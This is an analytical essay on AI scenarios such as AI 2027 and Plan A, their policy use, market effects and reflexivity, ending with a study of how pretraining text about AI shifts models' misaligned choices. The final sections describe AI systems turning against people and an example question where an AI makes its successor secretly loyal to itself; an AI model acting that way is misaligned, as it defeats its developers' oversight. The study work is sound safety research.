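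*AI 2027* came from a more systematic search for surprises of this kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked alone for a couple of months before others joined. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024, and stopped to run war games when they reached the strangest parts of 2027. In these games, each player pursued the goals of an assigned role. The team considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario, but wrote their own version and borrowed ideas from the games. The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024. More than 100 people commented on it at the end of that month, and the team spent the next couple of months working on their comments and the website.

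In one of the games, players asked a very capable AI to build a reliable lie detector. Leaders who distrusted each other could then question each other's officials every day about treaty violations, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. But the president in the game also used the device to test the loyalty of his own people. Many turned out to be disloyal, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't thought about lie detectors until then.

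Neither example shows that these things will happen. The game isn't evidence that anyone can build such a device, but it suggests that people who propose one for checking treaties should also ask who else would use it. Researchers can check the idea about trailing companies by comparing what companies say about regulation before and after they fall behind. The same idea appears in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, where the leading company's nearest American rival urges the government to slow development. This is weak confirmation, because the centre thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for advice on its scenarios.

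### Writing a policy out as a story

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a way to test policy proposals. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody in the story is passing up an obvious way to get more of what they want.

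The group's own example comes from writing *Plan A*, in which it wanted the US and China to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman coder. Both countries would have been racing until then, so each would probably look for ways to cheat and expect the other to do the same. A robust agreement would therefore need equipment that let each government check what the other's data centres were doing, but much of that equipment didn't exist. The group added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", and says that this also changed its real policy priorities.

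The fix also creates a deadline. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. For the deal to start in 2029, as the group hopes, work has to begin by 2027 or 2028. Someone who read only that the two countries "should agree to a pause" would have no reason to notice the deadline.

The AI Futures Project applies the same questions to other proposals. A government might respond to automation by retraining office workers, as governments have done before. But if AI can do all office work, the workers need to move to physical or personal jobs, and the writer has to say how many such jobs there are and how long it takes AI researchers to automate those too. Someone who wants America to beat China to artificial general intelligence has to say what America does during the year before China catches up. America could choose very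 different policies, such as sabotaging China's programme, sharing the technology or just enjoying the growth.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose half of all proposals would work, and a skilled writer can produce a plausible story for 95% of those that would and 60% of those that wouldn't. Passing then raises a proposal's chance of working from 50% to 61%, while failing lowers it to 11%. The group makes a similar point by comparing a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should require a blueprint but shouldn't accept a bid just because it includes one.

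The result also depends on which future the writer places the policy in. The group's last example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. The group places this law in *AI 2027* at the moment when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using an AI that it may not be able to trust, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. The law makes almost no difference there, because *AI 2027* describes a race that leaves the courts no time to act. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would test the law in a different story. The group accepts this and says that arguing over which story is plausible is part of the exercise.

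A harder problem is that the question about equilibrium assumes governments follow their interests. A reader objected to this, citing Trump's tariffs and export controls as decisions that seemed to come from ego or whim. The group's essay lets people act against their interests if the writer explains why. This keeps the story consistent but gives the writer more freedom to choose the outcome.

### One policy in several futures

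Testing a policy against more than one scenario reduces the risk of fitting it to only one. The Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones control it. The scenarios, each with two endings, range from "Plateau", where AI runs short of good training data and investors lose interest, to "Take-off", where AI systems run whole organisations by 2030.

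In the scenario "Big AI", a few American companies dominate the market for agents. One of its endings, "The agent economy", is among the more modest futures in this literature. By the end of 2027, agents can handle projects lasting several hours but still need frequent guidance. A year later, many rich countries report slightly faster growth. Freelancers and small firms that use agents do well, but many office workers struggle. The other ending, "Silicon blackmail", starts from the same events.

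| | The agent economy | Silicon blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| European AI | A European company trains a model that rivals most American ones | No European company can match the American firms |
| When Europe resists American pressure | One large American firm leaves and four stay | Two firms suspend service early, and a later standoff leads others to pause theirs |
| Economy in 2028 | Modest growth, partly from AI | US growth about one point higher, with rising unemployment |

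A European official might have to decide how strictly to enforce AI rules against American companies. Strict enforcement works fairly well in the first ending and is very damaging in the second, mostly because of whether Europe has its own AI to fall back on. The official might therefore want to secure an alternative before starting a confrontation. A single scenario would have made strict enforcement look either wise or reckless, without showing that the outcome depends on having that alternative.

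The set can't help with futures that the Centre for Future Generations removed when it narrowed down the combinations of answers to its nine yes-or-no questions. For example, the Centre ruled out an all-out US–China race in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without that speedup. Ruling out this one pair of answers removed 128 of the 512 combinations, a quarter of the total. The judgment is debatable, since the Centre's definition of such a race includes both governments spending more than $10 billion on it, and governments have spent more than that on less important things.

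The British government uses a similar method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces a set that officials and more than 70 experts developed in 2023. The 2023 set began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the final five. None of the new scenarios includes action by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. *Plan A*, by contrast, includes its authors' policy from the start, which makes it harder to compare with alternatives.

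### Rehearsing a crisis

A written scenario contains only the reactions its writers thought of, while a game adds those of its players. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports on 26 games that the research organisation ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The games covered two situations, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. Players faced a plausible crisis caused by artificial general intelligence and had to reason through its effects and their responses.

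A game typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours, which left each player about 7 to 12 minutes to speak. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government or led companies and civil society groups, and others studied AI policy or worked at think tanks. Note-takers recorded each discussion on a standard form. RAND then used an internal AI tool to combine the findings and had the results reviewed for accuracy and completeness.

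In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than unemployment insurance or retraining could respond. They pointed out that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could mean falling behind.

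This broad agreement is evidence about what experienced people expect and would ask for, but it isn't strong evidence that these things would happen. RAND's designers chose the crisis, and the players spent two hours discussing what to do about it. If doctors in 26 hospitals make the same diagnosis from the same X-ray, their agreement doesn't show how common the disease is. The players also came from similar professions and had probably read many of the same articles. No game included an economy in which their expectations could turn out wrong, for example because new jobs appeared for the displaced workers.

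This is still worth knowing, because if former officials can't say who would have the authority to act, the government probably has a gap in its plans, whether or not the crisis comes. RAND could learn more by telling half the groups that unemployment had reached 7% and the other half that it had reached 20%. If both halves asked for the same measure, that result would depend less on the starting point the designers chose.

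Some of RAND's recommendations make sense even if the crisis is unlikely. One is for Congress to approve emergency spending in advance, which would start automatically if job losses passed a threshold. This would cost very little if the threshold were never reached. It also addresses the delay in CitriniResearch's memo, where politicians argue while the economy declines. The proposals to pilot a basic income or a shorter working week cost more, so the case for them depends more on how likely the crisis is.

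The games don't provide that probability, but a separate RAND report from April 2026 advises analysts to use forecasts to structure their scenarios. A team could, for instance, treat an event forecast at 95% as background and write separate branches for one forecast at 50%. RAND disclosed that language models drafted the report, so readers have more reason than usual to check its sources, though they can easily judge the advice on its merits. Following it would make it harder for writers to base a scenario on an unlikely event without admitting it, but forecasts won't help with possibilities that nobody thought to ask about.

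### Plan A's deal and its economy

*Plan A* tries to show that a slower route to superintelligence is possible and desirable. Kokotajlo summarised its four principles in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (described in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments should buy time by preventing AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. Companies should publish their research, including how they train their models and what values they give them. Many companies and countries should have access to advanced AI. Everything should be reversible if the deal collapses.

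The deal starts with advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can design or make. The US and China therefore order these companies to sell only to licensed buyers, and inspectors check that they comply. The two governments also trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Each country continues to regulate its own companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre.

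In the story, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The systems stay in guarded data centres in case they can't be trusted. In 2040, the governments are confident enough to allow superintelligence.

Alexander explains why the group didn't choose a much longer delay. Arms control agreements often break down within a few decades. The inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the group calculates that a secret project using them could become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and software would also keep improving, until a small laboratory could train an AI that now requires a data centre the size of a city.

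A deal that collapses could be worse than no deal, because by then the world would have ten or a hundred times as much computing power and a new race would be faster. *Plan A* therefore places new data centres where the other side can destroy them if the deal fails. Critics have found this one of the plan's strangest features, particularly the idea that Canada would host some of them.

The economy changes quickly despite the slowdown. Growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and the countries agree to limit it to one doubling a year, partly for military reasons. If the US grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, compared with nearly half today.

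CitriniResearch's memo treats 10.2% unemployment as a disaster, but Kokotajlo describes life in this much more automated economy as materially "pretty great". The main difference is a citizens' dividend. Governments limit computing power, sell permits to use it, and pay the proceeds to everyone. In the small model of the displacement spiral, the dividend is equivalent to replacing all lost wages, so layoffs no longer reduce spending. Kokotajlo explains where the money comes from, while Jon Evans included a similar payment in his story without explaining its source. The dividend also leaves most people dependent on a government payment.

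The size of the dividend is somewhat suspect. Alexander gives it as $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for rapidly falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years. An economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold in that time, so either the dividend takes a much larger share of output or the figures depend heavily on the price adjustment. The larger figure makes the plan sound more attractive but isn't necessary, because people could live well on far less.

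*Plan A* puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo adds that even if they did, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Recommending an unlikely plan can still be reasonable. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If the plan reduced the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, each percentage point added to the chance of adoption would reduce the overall risk by about a third of a point. This calculation fails if promoting the plan mostly leads to a badly made version that is worse than none. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, considers this unlikely because he thinks transparency and verification would help even if governments did the rest poorly.

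### Would the two governments agree?

*Plan A* argues that China would accept the deal because it is losing the race and a deal would give its companies time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that giving them this time would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But if the deal kept America far ahead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back.

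A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for both to sign. Let the US have an 80% chance of winning a race and China 20%, and count losing as worth nothing. Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone. Under the deal, the chance of catastrophe is 15% and the countries share power equally. The US should then prefer the deal only if

0.5 × 0.85 > 0.8 × (1 − *d*)

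which requires *d* to be above about 47%. China gets at most 0.2 from a race and 0.425 from the deal, so it should accept at any value of *d*. Kokotajlo's own estimate of the danger is high enough for an American president to sign. A president who thought the risk was 10% would keep racing.

An unequal deal could attract a less worried president. If *d* were 30%, both countries would gain from any agreement that left the US with between 66% and 84% of the power. If *d* were below 15%, no division would benefit both. So Friedman's dilemma is sometimes avoidable, but it does count against the equal split in *Plan A*. Governments also can't divide power as neatly as this calculation does, and they would have to trust the division to last.

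Kokotajlo has since changed the order of his proposal. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese companies mostly build on American progress, so slowing American research would slow theirs too. China would have less to demand at the start, but a president would have to convince voters that America could slow down first without losing its lead.

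Other critics doubt that the deal would make AI safe. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a LessWrong reader argued that publishing AI research is dangerous because someone might discover a method of producing superintelligence on modest hardware, after which monitoring large data centres wouldn't help much. The reader wanted to limit such knowledge to researchers with security clearance. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors added that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems were safe.

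Whether openness is the better policy depends on where progress is likely to come from. If it comes mostly from computing power, openness does little harm and helps safety researchers. If a single clever idea could replace a thousand data centres, publishing it would be a disaster. *Plan A* also slows research on new methods to reduce this risk, but someone could still discover such an idea by accident.

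Nate Soares thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and he would prefer to shut AI development down completely. He still called *Plan A* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose a shutdown instead. *Plan A* takes a shutdown seriously but expects that governments would find it harder to agree on and maintain.

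### Analysis or advocacy?

In her introduction to the Kokotajlo interview, Jasmine Sun describes critics who say that *AI 2027* uses its authors' credentials to make disaster seem inevitable and hides how much people can still do. Another critic she mentions believes writers always frame forecasts and scenarios to advance their own goals. If so, a scenario is an argument for a policy presented as a prediction, and readers may accept the argument without noticing.

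Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, made a related objection to *Plan A*. As quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he wrote that scenarios combine description, prediction and recommendation in "one big story", and that the detail can make the story seem more coherent than it is. He also thought it was easy to design a scenario that favoured a particular outcome.

The plan disputes the last point. According to the plan, its writers often found that an idea they liked contradicted another part of the story, and they had to choose between the two. The missing verification equipment is an example, though in that case the story led them to add a step to the pause they already favoured. Consistency constrains a writer, but many different policies can each have a consistent story.

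The authors largely accept the criticism that they mix prediction with recommendation. They wrote a supplement to separate their assumptions from their hopes, and wish they had done it better. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, also had difficulty telling which events were goals and which were included for realism. The authors argue that other ways of recommending AI policy are worse, because most policy papers let their writers avoid any definite claim about the future.

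The exchange with Krier gives some support to this defence. He could object to particular features of *Plan A*, such as equipment that monitors network traffic and a heavy tax on AI systems that persuade people. He would have had nothing so specific to object to if the paper had only called for "international cooperation on safe AI". *Plan A*'s authors admitted that they weren't happy with the tax and asked for someone to improve it.

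Krier's most serious objection was that *Plan A* gives governments too much power. He argued that its monitoring would catch countries that cheat but do little to prevent governments from abusing their position. The authors replied that an American president can already take control of AI companies in an emergency and find out what happens in their data centres. They said their plan would let the public and other countries see this too. This reply addresses the worry about surveillance better than the worry about control, because publishing the reasons for a decision helps citizens only if they can still do something about it. In *Plan A*, governments also decide which research is too dangerous, limit computing power and pay most people's income.

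Krier also doubted the plan's economics, particularly how quickly companies and robots would replace workers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected dozens of reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), agreed that the projections were too optimistic, but thought the plan would survive much slower growth. That is probably true of the deal, which depends on AI being dangerous and not on 85% growth. It is less true of the dividend, though fewer people would need the dividend if automation were slower. Readers who don't expect superintelligence soon, such as the journalist Timothy B. Lee, have no reason to accept the slowdown, and Mowshowitz said they should plainly oppose the plan.

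Only people who read a scenario closely will see its assumptions. Mowshowitz expected most people to encounter *Plan A* as a few short claims, starting with "We should slow down AI development". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its prescription as "slow everything down", which leaves out that the economy in the scenario doubles every year. So for most of its audience, *Plan A* works as advocacy, however careful its supplements are.

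*Plan A* openly recommends a policy, but *AI 2027* and the RAND games leave readers to separate the evidence from the recommendation themselves. *AI 2027* is supposed to be a forecast, but Kokotajlo also hoped it would make people steer away from the dangers it describes. RAND uses what players said in a game to recommend what governments should do. Neither is dishonest, but comparing scenarios by people who want different things would help readers judge them. Kokotajlo has asked optimists at AI companies to write their own, with at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*. He was disappointed that those he had read didn't explain how AI would become safe or who would control it.

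### Have scenarios changed any decisions?

The clearest evidence that scenarios influence priorities comes from the people who write them. The AI Futures Project says that working out the US–China pause in its scenario made verification a higher priority for the group. This is a real effect, but changing a small organisation's recommendations is much easier than changing a government's policy.

Governments use scenarios to test policies. The UK's Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its earlier set this way, and that the set is in regular demand. But the office is reporting on its own work, and it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Departments could have used the scenarios and still done what they had already planned.

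Readership is even weaker evidence. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. He may have changed his mind, found support for something he already believed, or just found it interesting.

Funding decisions would be better evidence of a scenario's influence. Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology that *Plan A* needs. He doesn't say whether the scenario led him to recommend them, and he helped write it, so he may have had the same reasons for both.

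To show that a scenario changed a decision, an organisation would need to record its plans before reading the scenario or playing the game, then compare them with what it did. RAND could ask players for their preferred policies before and after each game, and again six months later. A few groups could spend the same two hours on an ordinary briefing instead, to show whether the game added anything.

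Alexander argues that *Plan A* is worth publishing even without early results of this kind, because major political change happens in crises, when governments tend to take up whatever plausible plan is ready. If he is right, a plan could have no visible effect for years and then matter a great deal. But the same argument would justify almost any unused plan, so a funder can't use it to decide which scenarios are worth paying for.

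## Can a scenario change the future it describes?

A scenario can affect events even if no government adopts it as a plan. Investors may sell shares after reading it, companies may speed up because they expect their rivals to, and officials may act in time to prevent the harm it describes. AI companies also train their systems on text from the internet, some of which is about AI systems that turn against people.

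In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a prediction that comes true because people believe it. His example was a sound bank that fails after a false rumour makes its depositors withdraw their money. The term "reflexivity" covers both this kind of prediction and the kind that defeats itself, as when drivers hear a forecast of heavy traffic and stay at home.

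### The market fall of 23 February 2026

CitriniResearch published its memo on Sunday, 22 February. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04% (Edwards 2026, *With his tariff plan in tatters*, Fortune) and the Dow Jones fell 821.9 points, or 1.7% (*Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, City AM). DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling, while Krugman wrote only that it may have played a role.

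Investors had other news to react to. The US Supreme Court had just ruled against President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded by announcing new ones, first at 10% and then at 15%. S&P 500 futures were down 0.22% before trading opened on Monday, and *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization* (Edwards, 2026) linked the early selling to tariffs. Anthropic had also announced new features for its coding agent, Claude Code.

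| Shares | Fall on 23 February | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.04% | Some companies |
| Software companies | 3.82% | Some companies |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes |
| American Express, KKR, Blackstone | At least 6% | Yes |
| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | At least 4% | Yes |
| IBM | 13.15% | No |

The figures for companies in the memo come from Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* and from a Wall Street Journal report that Thompson quotes. IBM had its worst day since 2000, but heise online's *Nervous stock markets* points out that the memo doesn't mention IBM and suggests that Anthropic's announcement may have hurt the company. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, also links IBM's fall to Claude Code and adds that IBM pulled down the Dow, so IBM accounted for part of the 800-point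 drop that made the memo famous.

The memo came out before the fall, so it could have contributed to the fall. But the tariff news and Anthropic's announcement also came first, and timing alone can't show how much each contributed. Companies in the memo fell much more than the market, which is weak evidence that the memo had an effect. However, CitriniResearch chose them because they looked vulnerable to AI, so any AI scare would probably have hit them hard. A larger scare came on 12 February, before the memo existed, when the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold companies that AI might harm, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*.

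The falls in card company and private equity shares are the best evidence that the memo had an effect. Better coding tools give investors little direct reason to sell American Express or KKR, whereas the memo explained how AI agents could avoid card fees and how loans to software companies could go bad. Tariffs could also hurt card companies by reducing consumer spending, but they don't explain such a large fall very well. The memo probably lowered these share prices, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall in the whole index it caused. Estimates that it "erased $300 billion" (Prof G Media) or moved a trillion dollars (Thompson) seem to attribute the entire fall to the memo.

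### What an event study could add

An event study tries to isolate the effect of news on a share by subtracting the return that investors would normally have expected that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × benchmark return)

The researcher estimates *α* and *β* from the share's earlier behaviour. If DoorDash usually moved 1.5 times as much as the S&P 500 and *α* was about zero, it should have fallen about 1.6% on 23 February. The other 5 percentage points of its fall would be abnormal but would still include the effects of any other news about AI.

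There doesn't seem to be a published event study of the memo itself. The closest is *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which looks at 31 companies around 24 February and attributes the main pattern to news about what Anthropic's agents could do. Eight companies that sell or maintain older business software, including IBM, had an average abnormal return of −6.39% from 23 to 25 February, or −0.92% without the 23rd. About 5.5 points of the fall therefore came on that Monday, when investors were also reacting to the memo. IBM accounts for at most about 1.6 of those points, so the other companies must have fallen sharply too.

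The study's comparisons make it even harder to separate the two causes. Its sixteen financial companies, which had an average abnormal return of −2.61% over the same three days, include American Express and Capital One, which both appear in the memo. Its benchmark is a group of seven software and infrastructure companies, including ServiceNow, whose decline CitriniResearch had just described in detail. If the memo pushed the benchmark down, subtracting the benchmark's return hid part of the memo's effect.

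A better study would pair each company named in the memo with a rival that was equally exposed to AI but not named. If the named companies' shares fell further than their rivals', the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much being named lowered their share prices. It would still leave out any effect the memo had by spreading fear across the whole market. Minute-by-minute prices, which often help in such studies, are less useful here because US stock exchanges were closed when the memo came out.

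A writer can also gain from readers' reactions. Alap Shah, who co-wrote the memo, confirmed that his hedge fund held short positions in businesses it expected AI to disrupt, so it would gain if their share prices fell. This gave him a reason to want the memo to alarm people, whether or not the mechanism was sound. It doesn't show that he doubted what he wrote, since investors often bet on their own beliefs.

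Moving share prices is also very different from starting the displacement spiral. A Goldman Sachs economist quoted by Edwards estimated that a 10% fall in share prices, if it lasted until the middle of the year, would reduce US growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. In proportion, a lasting 1% fall would reduce it by about 0.05 points. For the memo's scenario to come true because people read it, investors would have to do something more specific, such as rewarding companies for replacing staff with AI. Something like this happened later that week, when the payments company Block said it would cut 40% of its workforce, citing AI, and its shares rose 25%. Other chief executives may have noticed the rise, but Block is unlikely to have planned cuts of that size in the few days after the memo appeared.

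### Does *AI 2027* encourage the race it describes?

Any effect of *AI 2027* on AI companies would be slower and harder to detect than the market's reaction to the memo. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, argued that trying to predict AI accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She explained why in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica.

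Huang is one of the critics who think *AI 2027* makes one future look inevitable and hides how much people can still do. She blamed both its detail and its authors' credentials. In the story, whether humanity goes extinct or flourishes depends on whether a small committee votes 6–4 or 4–6 to slow down, which Huang found a bleak message for everyone who isn't on the committee. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing. Huang would have preferred the team to set out the main causes of AI progress and explain what people could do to change its direction.

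She and Jessica, her interviewer, also described how expectations can be self-fulfilling. Venture capitalists fund a technology because others are excited about it, and the money helps it win. Jessica also gave the example of the early Cold War. A government that expects its rival to escalate interprets everything the rival does as escalation, and responds in ways that make escalation more likely.

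The team had anticipated part of this. A comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a footnote in which they deny seeking a self-fulfilling prophecy and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" The footnote defends their motives, but Huang's objection is about the effect on readers, which doesn't depend on those motives.

By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect to have that much influence, and that recommendations would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public discussion to persuading a few powerful people to fix things. Huang thought he underrated his influence and should have published the forecast and the recommendations together. *Plan A* came out fifteen months after *AI 2027*.

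Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money, or cite the Chinese competitor in the scenario as a reason to cut corners on safety. He thought they would have found another excuse without it. He compared keeping quiet to not warning passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff, in case the driver hears and accelerates. But he admitted that the worry keeps him up at night a bit.

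Whether his defence works depends on what the companies want. Suppose there are two companies, and each values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 7 | 4 |

Suppose the company thinks its rival will race with probability *q*. Slowing down is worth 10(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 7(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, so the company slows down only if *q* is below 3/7, or about 43%. A story that raised *q* from 35% to 50% would make the company race instead of slowing down, even though both companies would be better off if they both slowed down. Huang and Jessica describe this danger. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 7, the company would race whatever it believed about its rival, and the story would make no difference. Kokotajlo's reply assumes that AI companies are in this position.

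The companies probably aren't all in the same position, and a company's position can change as it gains or loses a lead. Kokotajlo's two claims are also compatible only under certain conditions. If *AI 2027* has too little influence to speed up the companies, he needs a reason to expect it to have enough influence to slow them down. He could say that companies have already made up their minds while voters and officials haven't. This is plausible, but the benefit then depends on people outside the companies gaining some control over them, and Huang complains that the story gives those people so little to do.

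### When a warning works

If *AI 2027* frightened governments into restricting AI research and no AI took over, the forecast would look wrong, and skeptics could say the restrictions had been unnecessary. Something similar happened with the millennium bug. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

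If no disaster follows a warning, that is much weaker evidence against the warning when people took precautions. Suppose a reader thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the chance of disaster is 80% without precautions and 20% with them. If it is unsound, the chance is 5% either way. If nobody takes precautions and no disaster follows, the reader should lower the chance that the warning was sound to about 17%. If people do take precautions and no disaster follows, the reader should lower it only to about 46%.

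Publishing a probability can also make the probability wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast of *p* makes governments act strongly enough to reduce the chance to 0.4 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who publishes 40% cuts the true chance to 20%, and so turns out to have exaggerated. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is the solution of

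*p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*

which is about 27%. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often find such a number. But publishing 27% in this example leaves a greater risk of disaster than publishing 40%. A forecaster who wants a good score and one who wants to prevent the disaster would therefore choose different numbers, and neither of them usually knows how governments will react.

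Stating conditions in advance removes most of this conflict. A forecaster could say that US unemployment has a 30% chance of exceeding 8% in 2028 if Congress doesn't approve automatic payments to laid-off workers by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance if it does. If Congress approves the payments, only the 10% forecast counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking forecasts to choices in this way and agreeing beforehand on observable triggers for rethinking a plan.

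The forecaster still has to define the action precisely. CitriniResearch never specified which laws or payments would be enough to stop the spiral it described. If 2028 passes without a crisis, its admirers could credit almost any spending bill, and its critics could reply that no bill was needed.

Stating a forecast's conditions leaves a harder problem, because once a government acts, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster could claim a 90% chance of disaster without the payments, and if Congress approved them, no result could prove the claim wrong. Comparing many cases doesn't help if governments act mainly when the danger is greatest. Suppose alarming situations end badly 50% of the time without action and 30% of the time with it, while calm situations end badly 10% of the time. If governments act only in alarming situations, 30% of the cases with action end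 badly, compared with 10% of the cases without it, so useful precautions appear to cause harm.

The best available evidence often comes from earlier steps in the mechanism. If software companies had already started losing customers who had replaced their staff with AI, consumer spending had started to fall, and both recovered soon after the payments began, it would be reasonable to think the warning had been right. If neither step had begun when Congress acted, the payments may have been a sensible precaution, but they wouldn't show that the danger was real.

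### What AI systems learn from stories about AI

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to be a helpful assistant. A model pretrained on thousands of stories about treacherous AI systems might predict that an AI assistant behaves treacherously, and then behave that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant.

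In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several versions of a language model that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For one version, the researchers removed most writing about AI. For two others, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in dangerous situations, behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

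The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with a choice between two actions, one good and one "misaligned", meaning contrary to what the model's developers intended. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In a question based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions.

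| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices on questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

These results come from models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Text about AI clearly affected their choices, but good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The bad examples added six points on the questions they covered and none on the others.

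The effect of the good examples lasted. When the models had been trained identically as assistants and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained with good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained only on ordinary text. The model pretrained with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may have made it easier for later training to correct. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

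Adding good examples just in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as using them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices after assistant training instead of 13.2%. The models with good examples scored only 2–4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what an AI agent would do with real tools over several days. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and their later training left out methods that leading companies now use. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Their filter also removed ordinary discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so we can't tell whether removing the stories caused the improvement from 45% to 31%.

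The experiment is even weaker evidence about the effect of a single scenario. The researchers added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples during the main part of pretraining. A 30,000-word story is roughly 40,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of about 125,000 copies. Summaries, arguments and imitations give a famous scenario more weight than one copy would have, but *AI 2027* is still a tiny part of a model's training text about AI.

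Kokotajlo responded to the general worry before these results came out. He told jasmi.news that if an AI would take over because it had read *AI 2027*, its developers were building it wrong, and something else would probably have gone wrong anyway. He compared the stories to raccoons in a moon rocket's machinery, saying that the engineers should remove them but the astronauts still shouldn't board the rocket.

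He is right that nobody should trust a system just because its developers removed the frightening stories. Tice and colleagues' results support him, since the model that had read very little about AI still made the misaligned choice on 31% of the questions the documents covered. But he treats the stories as either causing a takeover or not mattering, while the experiment found that text about AI makes bad choices somewhat more or less common. If a system had a 20% chance of turning against people and stories raised it to 22%, the system would be untrustworthy either way, but the extra two percentage points would still be a serious harm. Companies also train their systems on internet text, whether or not they should.

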